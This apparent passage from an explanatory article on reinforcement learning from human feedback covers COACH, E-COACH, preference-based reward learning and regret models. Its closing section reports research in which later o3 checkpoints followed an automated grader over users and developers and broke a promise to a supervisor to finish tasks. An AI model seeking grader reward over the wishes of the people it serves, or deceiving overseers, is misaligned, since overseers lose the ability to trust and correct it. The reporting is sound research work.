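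TAMER behaved this way because it predicts the size of the feedback. Suppose it had learned to predict 10 for staying and 5 for moving forward. A reward of 1 for staying would lower the first prediction, possibly below 5. COACH makes an action more probable after any positive feedback, so mild praise can't discourage the action. The failure depends on the trainer changing the amount of praise, as happens when praise fades as the learner improves.

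The robot study is a demonstration, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used the feedback patterns that suit COACH, and the results were qualitative, with no success rates. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cautions that performance may depend on the trainer's expertise. The researchers also designed the image features by hand for these two objects. The robot used a variant of the update rule from the convergence argument, so the theory doesn't directly guarantee the robot's results. A later extension, Deep COACH, appeared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019).

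### Discounting and E-COACH

In 2021, Shah and colleagues identified a problem with how COACH weights states. In a policy gradient, the discount factor γ reduces both the credit an action receives for later rewards and the weight of decisions late in an episode. COACH doesn't use γ. Setting λ equal to γ can account for the first effect, but a decision at step 10 still counts as much as one at the start.

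They illustrated the problem with a choice between two directions. Going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the learner should go right, but COACH with a trace that doesn't decay adds the rewards to get 14 and goes left.

Setting λ to 0.5 would fix this example, but the weights on later decisions would still be wrong. Wrong weights matter when the learner can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately, because a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

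Their variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), counts the steps since the start of the episode. It multiplies feedback at step t by γ^t and uses a trace that doesn't decay:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γ^t f e

A decision at step k therefore gets credit for feedback at step t in proportion to γ^t, which equals γ^k × γ^(t−k). The first factor reduces the weight of later decisions, and the second discounts delayed feedback. On average, this gives the same update as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that changes the policy to increase total discounted reward. Such algorithms converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero but some changes could still improve the policy.

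REINFORCE's convergence result applies to E-COACH if the trainer's feedback is the task's reward. Advantage feedback also works. The actions a learner takes under its own policy have an average advantage of zero, so feedback for later actions cancels out on average and each decision is credited with its own advantage. Shah and colleagues accepted MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that the original COACH should also converge with advantage feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes COACH as converging when it interprets feedback as an advantage.

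The proof for right-or-wrong feedback is less general than it looks. E-COACH maximises the discounted total of 1s for right actions and 0s for wrong ones, so the proof has to show that the target policy earns the highest possible total. It does this by assigning that policy a total of

1 + γ + γ² + …,

with infinitely many terms. This assumes that the task, and the feedback, never end. If the episode stops at the goal, the learner may be able to collect more by putting off its arrival.

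On the garden path, a dog with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns 1 by going into the house from the last tile. If it steps back, comes forward again and then goes in, it earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Looping for ever earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, and is better than going in whenever γ is above about 0.62. Under these conditions E-COACH is a reward-maximising learner, and positive reward cycles return.

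In Shah and colleagues' own simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback. On the earlier grid, by contrast, rewarding right actions led Q-learning into cycles. The difference could be due to whether feedback continued after the learner reached the goal, which Shah and colleagues did not specify.

One remedy is to keep giving 1s after the dog enters the house, as though the task continued. Another is to give 0 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones. The highest possible total is then 0, which the dog can get only by making no mistakes. But this requires a trainer who punishes errors and never praises, and even punishment-focused trainers were rare among Loftin and colleagues' volunteers.

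Exact advantage feedback avoids the cycle without a special rule for the end of the episode. Suppose entering the house is worth 1 and the dog already goes in every time. Stepping back from the last tile has an advantage of 0.81 − 1, or −0.19, and coming forward again has an advantage of 0, so the dog receives a total of −0.19 for each loop.

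## What carries over to reinforcement learning from human feedback

COACH learns only while a trainer is watching. This is practical for a behaviour that a robot can learn in two minutes, but not for one that takes thousands of hours. In 2017, the year COACH appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way around this limit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They fitted a reward function to people's choices and used it to train the learner, even when nobody was there. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers later used versions of it to train ChatGPT and other language models.

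### Learning a reward function from choices

The learner starts with an untrained policy. From time to time, the system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them. The system fits a neural network to all the choices so far, and the network predicts a reward for every step. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward.

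To fit the network, the system needs a rule that links rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the rule is

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 3 and 2, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance. The network needs only a small correction if the person chooses that clip, and one almost three times as large, in the opposite direction, if they choose the other. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to 71%.

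The raters were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 of their choices, the learner nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, it made substantial progress on most of seven Atari games, though it never got past the first level of Qbert. Each of these experiments took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 choices in less than an hour. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so it gives little evidence of how much the outcome varies from rater to rater.

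### How the method differs from COACH

Christiano and colleagues cited MacGlashan and colleagues' work on COACH, but mainly to distinguish it from their own. They objected that its learner improved only during episodes in which a trainer gave feedback, which seemed to them infeasible for Atari games and prohibitively expensive even for their simplest tasks. They said they based their approach on other researchers' work on learning from preferences, so the citation is not evidence that RLHF grew out of COACH.

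| | COACH | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Judges what the learner has just done | Chooses between two clips |
| Reward function | None; feedback changes the policy directly | A neural network fitted to the choices |
| When the person must be present | Throughout learning | At intervals during learning |
| Feedback that depends on the current policy | Expected; ideally it equals the advantage | Not part of the model, which assumes a fixed reward function |

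Arzate Cruz and Igarashi made the same distinction in their survey. They listed a TurtleBot method that matches COACH among methods that shape the policy, and a query-based Atari method among methods that shape the reward function.

However, people need to keep making choices as the learner trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start, the learner later reached situations that the reward function did not cover. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Collecting choices throughout training prevented this kind of failure.

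The method can also tolerate some policy-dependent feedback, even though its model doesn't account for it. Suppose a rater has grown stricter as the learner improved and would now mark every clip down by 10 points. Both totals fall by 10, so under the formula the predicted choice stays the same. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE relies on the same property. The property doesn't help if the change in the rater's standard affects the two clips differently.

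Both approaches can also use the advantage. A COACH trainer supplies an estimate of it, whereas in the Atari experiments an actor-critic algorithm calculated it from the predicted rewards. Because the algorithm accounts for the learner's current policy, people giving feedback in RLHF don't need to adjust their judgements as that policy changes.

### Deep COACH

Littman and three co-authors tried to scale up COACH while keeping the live trainer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, they replaced the hand-designed image features with a neural network that worked from Minecraft's pixels.

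Such a network would normally need far more feedback than a person can give in a few minutes, so the researchers trained most of it without any. They first trained it to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images that a randomly moving agent had collected. They then froze those layers and used feedback to train only two small layers on top. They also stored each response with up to ten steps that led to it, so the learner could reuse it many times. They kept the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few presses could change which action was most likely.

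The learner had two tasks in a room that was a 10-by-10 grid. One was to reach a gold block in the centre, and the other was to walk clockwise around the edge. It learned both in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 responses. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, failed at both and sometimes got stuck repeating one action. A neural-network version of TAMER reached the block reliably, but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On the patrol it stopped often, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned.

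Two of the paper's authors were the only trainers, and they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. They ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. The study shows that live feedback can train part of a neural network, but it did not test whether people unfamiliar with the algorithm could do the training.

Reusing old feedback also fits poorly with the theory behind COACH. A trainer might praise a clumsy learner for a mediocre step, and the stored praise would keep encouraging that step even after the learner could do better. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how often the learner takes an action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge it.

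The paper compares its approach with that of Christiano and colleagues, whose learners needed few human choices but millions of steps of practice. Littman and his coauthors suspected that direct feedback could reduce the practice needed, but they did not test this on Atari games. Their learner needed only hundreds of steps, on much simpler tasks. Reducing practice may justify a trainer's full attention when the learner is a robot that wears out, but when a program can practise easily in simulation, it is more important to save human time.

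### What a choice between two clips means

The choice formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox, Stone and several colleagues later questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). They proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that comes closer to the best available behaviour.

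Suppose the dog on the garden path gets a reward of −1 for each step until it is in the house, with no discounting. In one clip, it starts on the third tile and walks into the house in two steps. In the other, it starts on the same tile and takes two steps back to the first. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the total-reward model predicts that each will be preferred half the time.

When each action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

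V\*(first state) − (total reward + V\*(last state)),

where V\* is the state value under the optimal policy. The third tile is worth −2 and the house 0, so the clip that ends in the house has a regret of −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0. The first tile is worth −4, so the other clip has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. With negative regret in place of total reward in the choice formula, the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the dog that goes home.

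Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then compared pairs of short clips. The average prediction error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted best but still left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

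With small sets of choices, reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the total-reward model, but with large sets, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the total-reward model. Without that data, its reward functions led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

#### Regret and the advantage

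Regret resembles the advantage that COACH uses. The regret of a clip is the negative sum of its actions' advantages relative to the optimal policy, whereas COACH uses advantages relative to the learner's current policy. This link is an inference from the formulas rather than a documented influence, since Knox and colleagues developed regret as an alternative to total reward.

In the earlier example of three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle action's advantage fell from +4.85 to −4.85 as the learner improved. Measured against the optimal policy, its score is always −5. No action can score above zero on this measure, so regret cannot represent praise for improvement. In MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, regret could explain why people punished the detour after passable or good behaviour, but not why they praised it after bad behaviour.

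Much of this difference disappears when people choose between two clips, because the middle action is 5 worse than the best one whichever policy serves as the baseline. The two measures can still disagree when an action's value depends on what the learner will do next. For example, a perfect dog would take a shortcut along the top of a narrow wall, so stepping onto the wall has no regret, but the same step has a negative advantage for a dog that would probably fall off. The delivery experiment compared regret with total reward, so it doesn't show whether people judge actions by regret or by advantage.

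#### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people choose by regret, fitting their choices with the total-reward formula yields an approximation of the optimal advantage rather than a reward function. A learner can use this approximation directly, without further reinforcement learning, by taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

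Treating the optimal advantage as a reward does no harm if the values are exact, because the best action in every state then earns 0 and any worse action earns less. On the garden path, stepping back from the last tile has an optimal advantage of −2 and coming forward again has one of 0, so each lap loses 2. But adding the same number to every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips is chosen, so values fitted to those choices can all be off by a constant. If they are all 1.5 too high, each lap gains 1, and a reward-maximising dog will pace for ever. This is the positive reward cycle again, and it occurs here without anyone praising the dog for pacing. A dog that takes the highest-valued action in each state still goes into the house.

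Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with the reward for the extra steps fixed at 0. This makes the fitted values less likely to drift up or down. They also simulated 1,080 training runs on small grids. The two ways of using the fitted values produced different results in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the better one could be predicted from whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost reward.

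They also applied this reading to ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. In training such systems, raters compare whole responses, and the model learns to maximise the predicted score of its next response without counting later turns. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER. A discount factor of 0 is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer can affect the rest of a conversation, but if the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes those effects. Knox and Stone had defended TAMER in much the same way.

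The argument offers an explanation for existing practice, but there is little direct evidence for it from language models. The training procedure is the same under either interpretation, so the success of these systems can't show which one is right. The evidence that people choose by regret comes from a delivery-van task in which participants knew the rewards and could often tell a good move from a bad one, but someone comparing two medical answers may not know which will serve the patient better.

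### How people judge language models

The meaning of a choice also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model. The researchers showed one set of participants the total reward or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one of these measures, and in the third experiment changed only the wording of the question.

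Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their choices close to the intended model. Showing the numbers isn't practical because it requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but when participants had to apply it to a new task, their choices no longer fit one of the models, perhaps because the exercise had tired them. Changing the question helped only for some models in some settings.

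These experiments also used sequences of moves. Most language model training treats each response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between total reward and regret. That difference would matter more for training on long conversations or multi-step tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reviewed research on people who label data for AI systems. In studies by Treiman and colleagues, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. This fits the idea that feedback is a message, because they chose their answers for the effect on the learner. Buyl and colleagues found that raters have considerable discretion in how they apply principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often differ.

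Neither finding settles whether raters become stricter as a model improves, which would be the closest parallel to MacGlashan and colleagues' result. If they do, scores out of ten from different months may not be comparable, whereas a rater who compares two responses from the same model can apply the new standard to both.

### Serving the grader or the user

Littman and his collaborators usually studied learners with a single trainer, who gave the feedback and decided what counted as success. A language model can be rewarded by one source during training but be meant to serve other people, so researchers can test which it follows when the two disagree. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI did so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

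Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. An automated grader had scored the model's work, so the experiment did not test RLHF itself. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what the grader and other parties wanted. For example, one copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, while another learned the reverse. If both copies wrote code in the style they associated with the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

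Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the grader wasn't involved in the conflict, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

A further test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

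| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the terms of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the late version behaved more like a reward-maximising learner than an action-signalling one. An action-signalling learner would treat a grader's scores as evidence of what its developers want, so it would have less reason to follow those scores after learning that the developers want something else. The comparison is only partial, because the tests measured how the model responded to beliefs about reward, not whether it planned ahead to collect more reward.

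The measurement also has weaknesses. When the researchers trained another model to please users, the method still measured a slight preference for the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attributed this to that model's training, but the result is a reason to rely more on the change during o3's training than on the exact level at any one stage. That increase was also weaker and less consistent in two of the four main coding tests.

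They worry most about what such a model will do when it believes that no grader is watching or that it can fool the grader.
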